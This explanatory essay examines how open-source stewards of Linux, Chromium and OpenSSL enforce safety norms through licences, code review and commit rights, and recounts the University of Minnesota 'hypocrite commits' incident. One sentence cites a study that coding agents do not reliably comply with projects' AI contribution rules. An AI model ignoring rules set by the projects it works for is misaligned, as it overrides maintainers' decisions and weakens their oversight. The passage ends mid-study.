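# Can open-source project stewards enforce safety norms on their contributors?

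## Who holds which powers in an open-source project

Open-source software is software whose authors publish its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, under a licence that lets anyone run it, study it, change it and pass it on. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, runs most web servers and, inside Android, most phones. Chromium is the code beneath Google Chrome and several other browsers, and OpenSSL is a library that other programs use to encrypt internet connections. People from many companies, and people from none, write these programs together, and no single employer can give them all orders. Each project nonetheless has a person, committee or foundation with the final say over its official version. That is the project's steward. (European Union law uses the word more narrowly, for certain organisations that support projects.)

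A flaw that one volunteer adds to OpenSSL can end up on millions of machines, so it matters whether a steward can hold contributors to rules meant to prevent harm. The same question arises when many parties build an AI model in the open, contributing data and computing power as well as code.

### The licence and the official repository

Open-source licences are usually judged against the ten conditions in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). These require a licence to let people redistribute the software, modify it and distribute modified versions. The licence may not exclude any person, group or field of use, such as business or genetic research. It may require modified versions to carry a different name or version number, so that users can tell whose work they are running.

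The licence does not give anyone a right to take part in the project. Robles and German (2026) point out in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* that users may freely copy and alter the code but cannot require the project's maintainers to review their changes, let alone accept them.

Most projects record their changes with a program called Git, which gives every developer a full copy of the repository and has no technical feature that marks one copy as the official one. Git's *Distributed Workflows* describes a convention in which one canonical repository represents the official project, and everybody else copies from it and asks its maintainer to accept their changes. A steward's power over code is mostly control of that repository, which matters because companies, other projects and ordinary users get the code from it rather than from the thousands of other copies.

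Control includes deciding who may propose a change. Robles and German reviewed the AI-related contribution policies of 209 projects and describe several projects that have recently restricted outside code. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, takes code by invitation only. The web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests (proposed changes submitted through a hosting site such as GitHub). Ghostty, a terminal program, lets newcomers submit code only after a maintainer has vouched for them. All three still accept bug reports and discussion. Robles and German attribute the shift to AI agents, which now often let a maintainer write a change with less effort than reviewing a stranger's. In 2026, GitHub added settings that let a project switch pull requests off or limit them to collaborators. None of these restrictions conflicts with an open-source licence.

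### Contributors, maintainers, stewards and foundations

A contributor is anyone who proposes a change, whether or not they have any rights in the project. A maintainer is responsible for part of the project, reviews changes to that part, and accepts them or passes them on. Commit rights are the technical permission to change the official repository directly. Maintainers usually have these rights, but the titles have no fixed definitions, and Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* leaves each project to define them.

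Stewards come in several forms. The simplest is a founder who keeps the final say, called a "benevolent dictator for life". Linux still works this way. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with Debian, a complete operating system built around Linux, which began moving from founder rule to annual elections in 1997, and with the programming language Python, which now has an elected board.

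A foundation is a non-profit body that holds a project's money, trademarks and legal responsibilities, but it often has no say over code. The Apache Software Foundation gives its many projects servers, mentoring and legal help with licences. *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson et al., 2023) reports that the foundation lets each project decide how to admit new contributors and whether members review changes before or after they enter the repository.

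### One patch, from author to user

Suppose a programmer, Ana, finds that a malformed picture crashes a widely used library for reading image files, and that an attacker could exploit the crash. The licence lets her copy the official repository and repair her copy without asking anyone, but that protects only her. To reach other people, she publishes her altered copy and asks the maintainer of that part of the library to accept the change, called a patch. The maintainer reviews the code and may send it back because it needs a test, even though the repair works. Ana may then write the test or lose interest.

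If Ana writes it, the maintainer merges the patch, adding it to the official repository, or in a larger project passes it to someone who can merge it. In Linux, only the founder, Linus Torvalds, can merge into the main repository. If Ana had held commit rights, some projects would have let her merge the patch herself and reviewed it later.

Most users get the library from a distributor, such as Debian's volunteers or a company like Red Hat, rather than from the official repository. The distributor builds its own version and may delay, alter or omit Ana's patch. Distributors do use that freedom. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, they tend to be reluctant to enable drivers still in the kernel's holding area for unfinished code. Users then choose whether to install the update.

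Each person in this chain can pass the patch on or decline to, but nobody can order anyone else in it to act. A foundation, if the library has one, may pay for the server but does not handle the patch. Once the patch is merged, the project has little power over Ana. According to the Linux kernel documentation, authors should keep looking after their merged code, but the only consequence it names for forgetting is leaving a poor impression.

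### Three kinds of safety norm

A safety norm is a rule meant to prevent harm. Such rules govern different things:

- what a contribution contains: "every change to how the program behaves must come with tests";
- how someone made it: "say whether an AI tool wrote any of this";
- how people use the result: "do not run this program in a weapon".

Norms on content suit the chain just described, because the evidence is in the patch. Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, found a rule close to the example at Paddle, a Chinese framework for building neural networks. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, a 2026 paper that applies the economics of shared resources to Linux, compares buggy contributions to pollution, because contributors don't use up the shared code but can add something harmful to it, which maintainers are there to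 limit.

When a norm covers how a contribution was made, the contributor has the evidence of compliance, because reviewers see only the finished work. Many projects now have such norms about AI, from requiring contributors to disclose the AI tools they used to banning AI outright. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) concludes that bans need enforcement from outside the coding agent.

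The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition forbids licences from restricting fields of endeavour, so a project that adds a rule against use in weapons to its licence no longer meets the definition. A steward can still ask users to follow the rule, but the request is not legally binding.

### What enforcement needs

Enforcing any of these norms requires four things. The rule must be checkable, like "include a test with each repair" rather than "write secure code." There must be a way to detect breaches and a sanction that offenders would rather avoid. Offenders must also lose something they value by leaving, since otherwise they have no reason to accept the sanction.

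Employers usually have all four powers. A company can write its rules into contracts and procedures. Its staff work on its machines, so it can log what they do. It can discipline or dismiss them, and dismissed staff lose their salary. It also has a chain of command. Stack Overflow's *open source governance benevolent dictator or decision by committee* (2020) describes one in which team leads approve changes, directors and product managers choose features, and executives make the big decisions.

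An open project can write a checkable rule as well as any company can, but it is less able to detect violations, because the steward sees what contributors send and little of how they work. The steward's everyday sanction is to refuse a change, which matters to the contributor only as much as they wanted it accepted. The steward can also revoke the role or access of people with commit rights. The power stewards most often lack is the power to make leaving hard. A contributor who quarrels with the steward keeps the code, because the licence guarantees it, and may start a fork, a copy developed separately under other control, though the fork does not bring the official name or the users along. Fast Wonder Blog, whose author has managed people in companies for more than twenty years, describes open-source leadership as influence without power.

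Many contributors are employed by a company rather than by the project. A company that pays ten engineers to work on Linux can make them follow a rule or tell them to stop contributing. If a company is the steward and also employs most of the developers, it has an employer's powers over its own staff but only a volunteer project's powers over other contributors.

### Written rules and actual practice

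Few open-source projects write down who holds which powers in a file labelled as governance. In *Governance in Practice*, Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026) collected 8,000 popular GitHub projects, the 1,000 with the most stars (users' bookmarks) under each of eight licences, and searched them for files with "governance" in the name. They found 72 files, of which 54, from 0.67% of the projects, had usable content. The true share of projects with written rules must be higher, because this search would miss rules kept under other names, such as the Linux kernel's documentation page on its merging process.

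Oliveira and colleagues extracted every role from the 54 files, with its scope, its privileges, its duties and the way people gain or lose it. A role's title was a poor guide to what the role involved. One project's "maintainer" reviews code, manages releases, sorts bug reports and represents the community, while another project splits those jobs among several people. The roles overlapped so much that clustering software could not sort them into stable groups, and the researchers did it by hand. They call the typical result the Maintainer Paradox, in which documents meant to spread authority concentrate it in the maintainers. An outsider who knows that a project has maintainers therefore still doesn't know whose job it is to look for breaches of a safety norm, or whether that person has time to do it.

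Noori and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of the governance file in 637 GitHub projects, reading the files as records of a shift from a founder's sole control to shared rule. On average, the number of role types in a file rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the number of action types from 3.86 to 4.46. Later files were longer, however, and when the researchers compared equal amounts of text, each increase shrank to slightly over 0.2. Only 279 of the projects had versions from different days, so the evidence of growth comes from those projects alone.

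In the files, words of permission such as "can" and "may" outnumbered prohibitions such as "cannot" by 40 to 1. Actions that involve an exchange of value, which include both paying and penalising people, made up 0.07% of the actions in the first versions and 0.05% in the latest.

Penalties might be recorded outside those files, so Qiu and colleagues' wider search is relevant. They collected 109 documents, dating up to the end of 2024, from the neural-network frameworks Paddle, PyTorch and TensorFlow, including contribution guides, templates, codes of conduct and blog posts. Under rewards and sanctions, they found only certificates, public thanks and awards, plus cash prizes and internships at Paddle. They classified codes of conduct separately, as rules about permitted behaviour, so the projects do have some means of discipline. Rules about how to submit work mostly appeared in a project's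 first two years, while rules about who holds which role tended to come later.

Chakraborti and colleagues tried to compare written rules with practice in the Apache Incubator, the programme through which new projects join the Apache Software Foundation. Projects in the Incubator eventually either "graduate" into the foundation or retire. The researchers split the Incubator's policies into 422 rules and compared these with the developer mailing lists of 208 projects, using language models to sort the recurring activities in the emails into 42 topics. They dropped 106 of the rules because the emails hardly touched on them.

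On the remaining topics, the number of rules had no significant relation to how much governing the projects did (a correlation of 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match). Projects spent their effort on things like patches and builds, for which Apache has few rules. Where Apache had many rules, the emails resembled the policies more closely, with a correlation of 0.744. I would be cautious about that second correlation, because the researchers scored each activity by its similarity to the closest rule on its topic, and a topic with thirty rules offers more chances of a close match than a topic with three. Similar wording also doesn't show that the projects followed the rules.

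Closely following the policies on the most heavily regulated topics also did not predict which projects graduated. Projects that put more routine effort into handling patches were more likely to graduate, and those that put more effort into reports to the Incubator were less likely. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that the extra reports are a symptom of trouble, because the Incubator asks struggling projects to report more often. Their findings are correlations from one foundation, and they warn against treating them as causal.

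The Incubator does have something close to an employer's power, though over whole projects rather than individuals. It can check whether a project meets its graduation criteria, which are at least two releases, releases that comply with the Apache licence, and committers from at least three separate organisations. It can monitor projects because Apache expects them to do their business on public mailing lists. It can refuse to let a project graduate, and a project that retires loses the foundation's support. But this kind of pressure can drive away the volunteers it was meant to guide. Apache Gossip, a small project, struggled to keep up with the regular reports that the Incubator required, and it eventually retired.

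## How a change is accepted into Linux, Chromium and OpenSSL

Apache's Incubator evaluates whole projects, and only a few times in each project's life. Linux, Chromium and OpenSSL evaluate individual changes, and Linux and Chromium do so many times a day. All three expect someone other than the author to review a change before it enters the official repository, but they enforce this differently. Chromium's servers reject changes that lack the required approvals. Linux relies almost entirely on maintainers to follow the custom. OpenSSL has strict written rules but leaves much of the checking to its committers.

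### Linux

A contributor emails a kernel patch to the public mailing list for the part of the kernel it changes and to that part's maintainers, who are listed in a file called MAINTAINERS. Anyone may reply, and the contributor often posts several versions before the objections stop. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel should still build and run after every patch in a series. Contributors also should not mix a critical security fix with reformatting, because reviewers may well pass over the whole patch, including the fix.

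Once satisfied with the patch, a maintainer applies it to their own copy of the kernel, called a subsystem tree. Other developers combine these trees into a test version called linux-next, where conflicts between them show up. Every two or three months, Torvalds opens a "merge window" of about two weeks, and the maintainers send him pull requests, which are emails asking him to copy the changes in their trees into his. They label each batch with a cryptographically signed tag so that Torvalds can check who sent it. After the window closes, he accepts mostly fixes for six to ten weeks, then releases the new version.

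Torvalds cannot read everything he merges. Of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he chose 112 himself, according to the Linux kernel documentation. He looks closely at some pull requests, but he usually trusts the maintainers not to send him bad patches, and they trust the maintainers below them. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust. LWN, a news site that follows kernel development, found in 2021 that the large majority of patches still passed through at least one maintainer's repository before reaching Torvalds.

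Every Linux patch also carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the author's name and email address, which signals agreement to the Developer Certificate of Origin, reproduced in the kernel documentation's *Sign your work*. The author certifies that they wrote the patch and may release it under the kernel's licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that they are passing on, unchanged, a patch from someone who certified the same. They also accept that the record stays public indefinitely. Each maintainer who handles the patch adds a sign-off under the author's, and these lines remain in the merged patch.

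The certificate is about copyright, so someone who signs off doesn't promise that the patch works, has been tested or is safe. The "Reviewed-by" line comes closer. The person it names states that they have examined the patch and know of no problem that should keep it out, though they give no guarantee.

Software enforces very little of this procedure. Only Torvalds can write to the official repository, and the signature protects the last handover, to him. A script called checkpatch warns contributors about missing sign-offs and style errors, and the developers who assemble linux-next complain by email when a sign-off is missing. Some subsystems, such as networking, run automated tests on posted patches. But maintainers control their own trees and can apply a patch that fails any of these checks. No program checks that the patch was sent to a public list or that a second person read it.

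The kernel also has no separate security approval. A maintainer who thinks a patch is dangerous declines it, and Torvalds can refuse the whole batch that contains it. The nearest thing to a fixed safety rule is the one against regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Torvalds and the maintainers enforce it mostly after the merge, by reverting a patch when developers testing the new version find that it caused a regression.

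### Patches that skip the list

Public posting rests on habit, and *The Sound of Silence* (Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues, 2020) examined how strong that habit is. The researchers subscribed to all of the roughly 200 public kernel mailing lists and collected 516,197 messages between May and the start of December 2019. They compared the patches in those messages with 30,396 commits (recorded changes in a repository) that were written in the same period and were in the kernel by version 5.4. Maintainers often edit a patch as they apply it, so an exact comparison would have missed many pairs. The researchers therefore scored each pair from 0 to 1 for similarity of code and description, and treated anything above 0.8 as the same patch.

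They found a public posting for about 96% of the commits. The other 1,240, or 4%, had none.

Some of the 1,240 are false alarms, because the matching failed or the author had posted the patch before the collection began. Another 64 were reverts, which many maintainers apply without posting them, and 48 came from Torvalds himself. The researchers then wrote to 18 people whose ordinary patches seemed to have bypassed the lists. Fourteen answered, and all confirmed it. One maintainer had put in 40 such patches in seven months and had not expected so many. Most were small style changes, but a few were invasive, and the maintainer agreed that those should have had a public review. The usual explanation was that the maintainer had forgotten to send the patch.

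Some patches miss the public lists for reasons other than forgetfulness. A single company, usually the one that makes the hardware, maintains some parts of the kernel. In some of these parts, Ramsauer and colleagues found patches that had appeared on no public list and whose author and maintainer worked for the same company. They infer that the company reviews such patches internally, where outsiders cannot see how carefully it does so.

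Security fixes skip the list on purpose. Kernel developers ask people to report serious vulnerabilities to a private address, so that attackers do not learn of a flaw before users have the fix. Twenty-nine of the unmatched commits fixed twelve such flaws. But the secrecy also makes these fixes easier to spot, because a commit with no public history stands out from the thousands that have one. Ramsauer and colleagues estimate that an experienced developer would need about ten minutes a day to look through the unmatched commits for security fixes. For most of the twelve flaws, an attacker doing this would have had between 2 and 179 days before the Linux distributions Debian or Ubuntu shipped the fix.

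The 4% figure counts patches that nobody posted, not patches that nobody reviewed. It leaves out a patch that a maintainer posts and then applies a week later without having received a reply. In version 6.16, released in 2025, 7,518 commits had a Reviewed-by line, 51.4% of the total according to LWN, and 9.4% had a line naming someone who had tested the patch. Some of the rest were also read, since a maintainer who applies someone else's patch normally reads it and adds only a sign-off. Patches that maintainers write and apply themselves, with no Reviewed-by line, may have had no second reader, and neither measurement shows how many of these there are.

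Daniel Vetter, a maintainer of the kernel's graphics code, argued in *Linux Kernel Maintainer Statistics* (2018) that the people at the top of the kernel's hierarchy do not apply the rules to themselves, especially on code review. *Measuring Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Bulwahn and Erdamar, 2021) found that maintainers made up 11% of patch authors, and that their share of the replies to posted patches was larger than their share of the patches. So a rule that everyone must post patches would probably get maintainers' work reviewed, if anyone could enforce it on them.

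### The Rust dispute

Torvalds seldom has to overrule a maintainer in public, but he did in February 2025, over code written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler prevents many of the memory errors common in C. The kernel is mostly written in C but has accepted some Rust since 2022. Rust drivers cannot conveniently call the kernel's C code directly, so developers write a layer of Rust around each C interface that drivers need.

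Abdiel Janulgue proposed such a layer for the kernel's DMA code, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the DMA code, refused it in January. He thought mixing languages would make the kernel far harder to maintain, and he wanted no Rust near the code he looked after. The Rust developers replied that their layer sat in a separate directory, that they would maintain it themselves, and that it only called the DMA code, as hundreds of C drivers already do.

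Nobody settled the matter for some weeks. Hector Martin, who led the effort to run Linux on Apple's computers, pressed Torvalds to decide and attacked the obstruction on social media. Torvalds rebuked him for the campaign, and Martin resigned as a maintainer. On 20 February, Torvalds replied to Hellwig in a public email that the patches did not touch the DMA code, so Hellwig could not veto them. He added that maintainers were free to ignore Rust, but those who did would have no say in how Rust code used their interfaces. Hellwig stepped down as DMA maintainer within days, and the Rust layer went into Linux 6.15, released that May.

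Kernel maintainers can therefore veto changes to their own files but not other people's use of them. A maintainer could impose a safety rule on their own subsystem without asking anyone, but would need Torvalds's approval to extend it to code elsewhere that depends on that subsystem. In the Rust case, the decision took about six weeks, with no vote, deadline or appeal procedure, and the dispute led two maintainers, one from each side, to step down.

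### Chromium

Google started Chromium, employs most of its developers and runs the servers they work on. An author uploads a change to Gerrit, a web tool for code review, which will not merge it until it meets certain conditions. The main condition is that an owner must approve each file the change touches, so a change that spreads across the browser may need several owners. Files named OWNERS throughout the source code list who may approve changes to a directory and everything beneath it. Gerrit determines which owners' approvals are still missing.

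The author then hands the change to the commit queue, which builds the browser for several operating systems, runs the automated tests and merges the change if they pass. A small group can override a missing owner's approval, and authors can skip the tests by adding a line to the change's description, mostly to undo a bad change quickly, but both actions leave a visible record.

Chromium's developers use this review system to enforce one of their most important safety requirements. The browser runs web pages in separate processes with few privileges, so that a malicious page that takes over its own process still cannot read the user's files. The processes communicate through defined messages, and a carelessly designed message can let an attacker escape. The OWNERS files therefore assign the files that define these messages to a short list of security reviewers. The directory's ordinary owners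 cannot approve changes to these files, and Gerrit blocks each change until a listed reviewer approves it, even if its author owns all the other code involved.

Other safety rules depend on people noticing violations. Chromium's Rule of Two allows code to have at most two of three properties: handling untrustworthy input, being written in a memory-unsafe language such as C++, and running with high privilege. The security team will generally refuse a feature that has all three. A script cannot reliably tell whether an input is trustworthy, so the rule works only if the author asks the security team or a reviewer spots the problem.

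A new feature for web pages in Chromium, such as a way for sites to use a phone's sensors, needs further approvals. Developers can merge the code early if it stays behind a switch that is off for ordinary users. Before turning the switch on for everyone, they send a message called an Intent to Ship to a public list. Privacy and security specialists each review the feature, as do people responsible for areas such as testing and business customers. Three members of a group called the API owners must then agree. Most API owners work at Google, but some work for other companies.

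The team records these approvals on a separate website, Chrome Platform Status. Whether a code change matches those approvals depends largely on people following the process, unlike the check on message files. It helps that the steward here is usually also the employer, so a Google engineer who switched on a feature that the privacy reviewers had refused would have to answer to a manager as well as to the reviewers.

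When an owner declines a change, the author can turn to the owners of the directory above, whose authority also covers the directories below it. The author can continue up the directory tree to the few people listed at the top. The message files are an exception, because their OWNERS rules exclude the owners of the directories above.

### OpenSSL since Heartbleed

OpenSSL had hardly any procedure for accepting changes when the Heartbleed bug became public in April 2014. The bug, a missing length check that let attackers read the memory of web servers, had gone unnoticed for a little over two years. Rich Salz and Tim Hudson of the OpenSSL team recalled in *OpenSSL after Heartbleed* that the project had basically two developers and about $2,000 a year at the time. Both did consulting for a living, which left them little time for outsiders' patches. After Heartbleed, companies that depended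 on the library funded the project through the Linux Foundation. By December 2014 the team had 15 members, four of them paid to work on it full-time.

OpenSSL introduced its review rules in steps. From July 2014, a core team member had to approve each submission. OpenSSL's *Face to Face* (2016) records that by October 2016 a team member's change needed one other member's review and an outsider's change needed two. At that point the team also began requiring its own members to use public pull requests, as everyone else did. OpenSSL's *Project Bylaws* (2017) created the role of committer, based on Apache's model. The team had rules of this kind before then but had not published them.

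OpenSSL's committer policy now requires two committers other than the author to approve every submission, whoever wrote it. If two committers write a change together, they need a third. After the second approval, the change waits 24 hours to give people time to object. But during a release the author's own review counts towards the two, and simple fixes to broken tests can skip the wait.

The OpenSSL team reviews security fixes in private, but they need the same two approvals as other changes, whereas a Linux fix on the private route has no fixed number of reviewers. OpenSSL's technical policies also require pull requests that add new functionality to include suitable tests, which is a simple, checkable safety requirement.

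OpenSSL automates less of this than Chromium does. The GitHub repository, where review takes place, is only a mirror. A committer merges each change by hand into a separate main repository, using scripts that add the reviewers' names and the pull request number to the record. The policy describes these scripts as a convenience and mentions no technical barrier that would stop a committer from pushing a change with one approval. The safeguards it describes are the public record and the day's delay, during which other committers can notice a missing approval.

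The rules for contested submissions have changed more than the rules for ordinary ones. For years OpenSSL had a management committee, and from 2019 a technical committee as well. Under its earlier committer policy, any member of either committee could stop a merge, for example over a safety concern, by putting a "hold" on the submission. Only that member or a committee decision could lift the hold.

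In 2024 OpenSSL dissolved its management committee and divided the committee's powers equally between two organisations (*New Governance Structure and New Projects under the Mission*, 2024). The OpenSSL Foundation serves non-commercial users and the OpenSSL Corporation serves commercial ones, and each has its own board of directors. The technical committee was removed from the bylaws in December 2025, and the current policy has no holds. Anyone may still object during the 24 hours. The committers then try to reach consensus, and if they fail, the directors of the two organisations decide. Each organisation can also act independently of the other, and neither the policy nor the bylaws cover a disagreement between the two about a merge.

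The reform introduced elections to give users and contributors a larger part in decisions. In May 2025 they chose technical advisory committees with seats for academics, committers, distributors, individuals, and large and small businesses, according to OpenSSL's *Technical Advisory Committees Election Results* (2025). The Foundation has since decided to combine its committees, and OpenSSL's *Foundation Advisory Committee nominations and election (2026)* (2026) invited candidates for terms lasting until September 2028.

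These committees only advise, however. Under OpenSSL's bylaws, the two organisations set policy, settle objections to changes, and appoint and remove committers. Their members elect the boards and choose new members. A contributor who wants a new safety rule can therefore vote for an adviser who favours it, but not for the people who could adopt it.

### Earning and losing commit rights

All three procedures depend on the people who can approve or merge changes, so a steward can enforce norms by choosing those people. Most projects don't write down how they choose them. Tan, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?*, started from the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and excluded those that were copies, abandoned, not in English or not really software. Of the remaining 734, 43 (about 6%) explained how to obtain commit rights. That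 is well above the share of projects in which Oliveira and colleagues found a governance file, partly because Tan's team also read each project's front page and the documents it linked to.

The 43 policies mostly require good code contributions, reviews of other people's changes and long-term participation. Many also require a nomination, often by an existing committer. Tan and colleagues sorted the requirements into nine themes, which range from handling bug reports to observing the code of conduct and don't include security.

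In the median project of the 734, under 2% of outsiders later became committers. This figure is rough because the researchers inferred commit rights from the name Git records as having applied each change, and one common way of merging on GitHub makes that record unreliable. They checked the method more carefully for two projects, the JavaScript system Node.js and the infrastructure tool Terraform, and used those to test which contributors become committers.

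In both projects, the best predictor of promotion was the proportion of a person's pull requests that maintainers had accepted. Writing more commits and reviewing more changes also helped. The chance of promotion fell the longer someone had been contributing, so most promotions came early. At Terraform, which the company HashiCorp leads, contributors backed by a company gained rights at a 70% higher rate than others. At Node.js, company backing made no significant difference.

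At Node.js, people who posted more offensive comments were slightly more likely to become committers, even though projects commonly ask candidates to set an example of good conduct. Software identified the offensive comments, and such tools make mistakes with programmers' blunt language. Tan and colleagues suggest that these people were persistent, outspoken experts. If so, the project put technical skill ahead of a behavioural norm, and the same could happen to any safety norm that is only one criterion among many.

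Either the OpenSSL Foundation or the OpenSSL Corporation can grant commit rights. To keep them, a committer must have written or reviewed at least ten merged commits in the previous two quarters. The project raised the minimum to ten in 2024 and checks it every quarter. According to OpenSSL's published statistics, its busiest committer, Tomas Mraz, did 1,636 reviews in the first half of 2026, and four others did more than 700 each. The threshold removes inactive committers, whose forgotten accounts would be useful to an attacker, but it is too low to spread the reviewing evenly.

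The OpenSSL Foundation and Corporation can also remove a committer for cause at any time. One organisation can admit a committer on its own, but the wording of the bylaws suggests that both must agree to remove one.

Chromium contributors become committers after roughly ten to twenty good patches and a nomination by an existing committer. Becoming an owner of a directory is a separate step. A Linux maintainer's power lasts only as long as the next person up the hierarchy is willing to pull from their tree, even if the MAINTAINERS file still lists that maintainer.

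Weak evidence from Debian suggests that letting more developers merge changes may be safer than keeping merge rights in few hands. *Engineering Formality and Software Risk in Debian Python Packages* (Gaughan, Champion and Hwang, 2024) compared how 182 packages were run with their "underproduction", meaning how far each package's upkeep lagged behind its importance to users. Projects in which a larger share of developers could merge were less neglected, and the difference was fairly large. This is probably because repairs wait less when more people can merge them. But the causation could also run the other way, since a healthy project has more trustworthy people to give merge rights to.

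Gaughan and colleagues also found slightly more neglect in projects with a more formal structure, but that result deserves less weight. Their formality score rises with a project's age, and older packages in the sample were more neglected anyway, so the score may reflect little more than age.

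## What code review catches and what it misses

Linux, Chromium and OpenSSL all rely on a second person to notice a harmful change before it enters the official repository. In August 2020, a research group at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux's reviewers would notice flawed patches by deliberately sending them some without warning.

### The Minnesota patches

Kangjie Lu, a computer scientist at the university, and his colleague Qiushi Wu wanted to know whether someone could get a security flaw into the kernel by hiding it in a small, plausible bug fix. They called such patches "hypocrite commits" and sent them from Gmail accounts under the names James Bond and George Acosta. This broke the kernel's rule that authors must sign off on patches under a real identity.

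The fullest account is *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers. It traces five patches:

- 4 August, from "Bond": a sincere repair that was not part of the trial. The sender had already set up the false name on the computer. By the time the maintainer reached the patch, developers knew the name was false and ignored it.
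- 9 August, from "Bond": a copy of a bad patch that someone had submitted before. The first reply came after seven hours, and the maintainers rejected it.
- 20 August, from "Acosta": a reviewer saw the error in under five hours and explained how to do the repair properly. The sender never took up the advice.
- 20 August, also from "Acosta": the researchers meant this one to be wrong, but they had misunderstood how the kernel handles the hardware, and the change was correct. The maintainer merged it.
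- 21 August, from "Bond": the driver's maintainer found it wrong six days later, and the sender apologised for the bother.

Three of the trial's four patches were actually flawed, and the developers stopped all three. The Board concluded that the review process "worked as intended", but three patches are weak evidence for that. Reviewers who missed half of all such patches would still catch three in a row one time in eight. At the 95% confidence level, the result rules out only miss rates above about 63%.

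The patches also came from strangers, whose work maintainers have the most reason to read closely. A reviewer can reject a patch without noticing the flaw that someone planted in it. A commenter on Boing Boing's *Researchers checked bugs into the Linux kernel* took the researchers' disclosure to mean that maintainers had mostly rejected the patches for other faults. A forum comment is a weak source, but if it is right, a more careful author might have gotten the planted flaws through review.

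One rule failed in the trial when a maintainer merged a patch signed with a fictitious man's name. This happened because reviewers have little means of checking a contributor's name, although they can check the code.

### The ban and the re-review

The researchers published their paper in November 2020, and a leading security conference accepted it. Other researchers objected within days, but the kernel developers took no action against the university until the following April, when another member of Lu's group, Aditya Pakki, posted a patch that seemed to fix nothing. Edge (2021), in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, describes what followed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, accused the group of experimenting on maintainers again. Pakki replied that the patches came from a new bug-finding tool. Kroah-Hartman did not believe him and announced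 that he would "ban all future contributions from your University" (quoted in Tom's Hardware), which has five campuses.

Kroah-Hartman had no technical way to block the university, so he told other maintainers to reject anything from a umn.edu address by default unless the sender could prove it was a valid fix. Each maintainer could choose whether to comply. The ban affected students who had nothing to do with the trial, and it would not have stopped the trial, which used Gmail addresses. Edge called the ban unfair to the rest of the university but saw no workable alternative.

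Kroah-Hartman also prepared to remove 190 of the university's earlier patches and set aside another 68 for closer inspection. Some of those 68 had already needed repair or removal, and he took this as proof that the submissions were "almost universally wrong". The re-review did not bear that out. The Board and more than 80 other developers went back over 435 commits, including some that the authors had sent from other addresses. They sorted them as follows:

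| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but other developers had already fixed or removed them | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code they touched was gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

About 15% of the commits were therefore wrong when a maintainer merged them, and most of those errors were still in the kernel in April 2021. This is better evidence about review than the trial was, because there were dozens of mistakes rather than three and, as far as the Board could tell, nobody had planted them. The 15% figure does not apply to the kernel as a whole, though, because most of the patches came from a few research projects that used automated tools to find particular kinds of bug, and the second readers were looking for errors. An incorrect patch is also not necessarily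 dangerous.

The Board said that repairing the relationship would require the university to improve its patches, ideally by appointing an experienced developer to review them before submission. Until then, the patches would "continue to find a chilly reception". The Board also said it would write a guide for researchers. It gave no date for the end of the ban.

The Linux Foundation had already sent the university a letter listing the steps it required. When the researchers apologised, Kroah-Hartman (2021) replied that he had nothing further to discuss until they had taken those steps. Pavel Machek (2021), another kernel developer, thought this needlessly harsh, doubted that Kroah-Hartman was speaking for the whole community, and asked whether the kernel developers owed the university an apology too. On 9 May, Kees Cook (2021) of the Board accepted the university's apology, thanked the group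 for its earlier bug fixes and looked forward to mentoring on both sides.

### The researchers' defence

In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), Lu, Wu and Pakki explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout" for the patches. They pointed out that none of the three flawed patches had entered the kernel, and that the 190 patches facing removal belonged to other projects and fixed real bugs. They had withheld the flawed patches from public view only to protect the reviewers who had answered them. They apologised unconditionally and soon withdrew the paper. The University of Minnesota's statement confirming the Board's findings (2021) is slightly too favourable to them. It describes all four trial patches as stopped at review, but the correct one was merged.

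The objection is that the researchers used people's time and trust without consent. The Board emphasized that one reviewer had tried to teach someone he took for a beginner, and it called reviewers' time the scarcest resource. Another researcher, who had complained to the conference, wrote in a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that an experiment that deceives people needs either their informed consent or close oversight by an independent committee. The university's ethics board did exempt the study, but apparently not until December, four months after the patches went out.

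Another LWN reader thought the comparison with medical experiments was overblown. He wrote that companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, and that a real attacker would never have admitted it. Someone replied that a senior person approves a phishing test in advance and that employees have accepted the terms of using the company's systems.

By that reasoning, a steward could authorise a blind test of its own reviewers. However, the Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* requires anyone who studies developers by interacting with them to fully disclose the study to each developer and get their explicit agreement. Reviewers who know that a flawed patch is coming will read more carefully than usual, so under this rule nobody can measure how often Linux's reviewers would miss one they weren't expecting. Most of what researchers know about review therefore comes from accidental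 flaws.

### What Chromium OS reviewers caught and missed

Chromium OS is the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops. Its developers, like Chromium's, review changes in Gerrit. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared Chromium OS reviews that caught a security flaw with reviews that missed one.

To find security weaknesses that reviewers caught, they searched the comments in 404,878 reviews from March 2011 to March 2019 for 105 words such as "overflow" and "exploit". Two of them read the results and kept the 516 reviews in which the reviewer had pointed to a real weakness and the code's author had acknowledged or repaired it. To find weaknesses that reviewers missed, they took 239 security bugs that the project later fixed and traced each one to the changes that introduced it. Reviewers had approved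 374 such changes.

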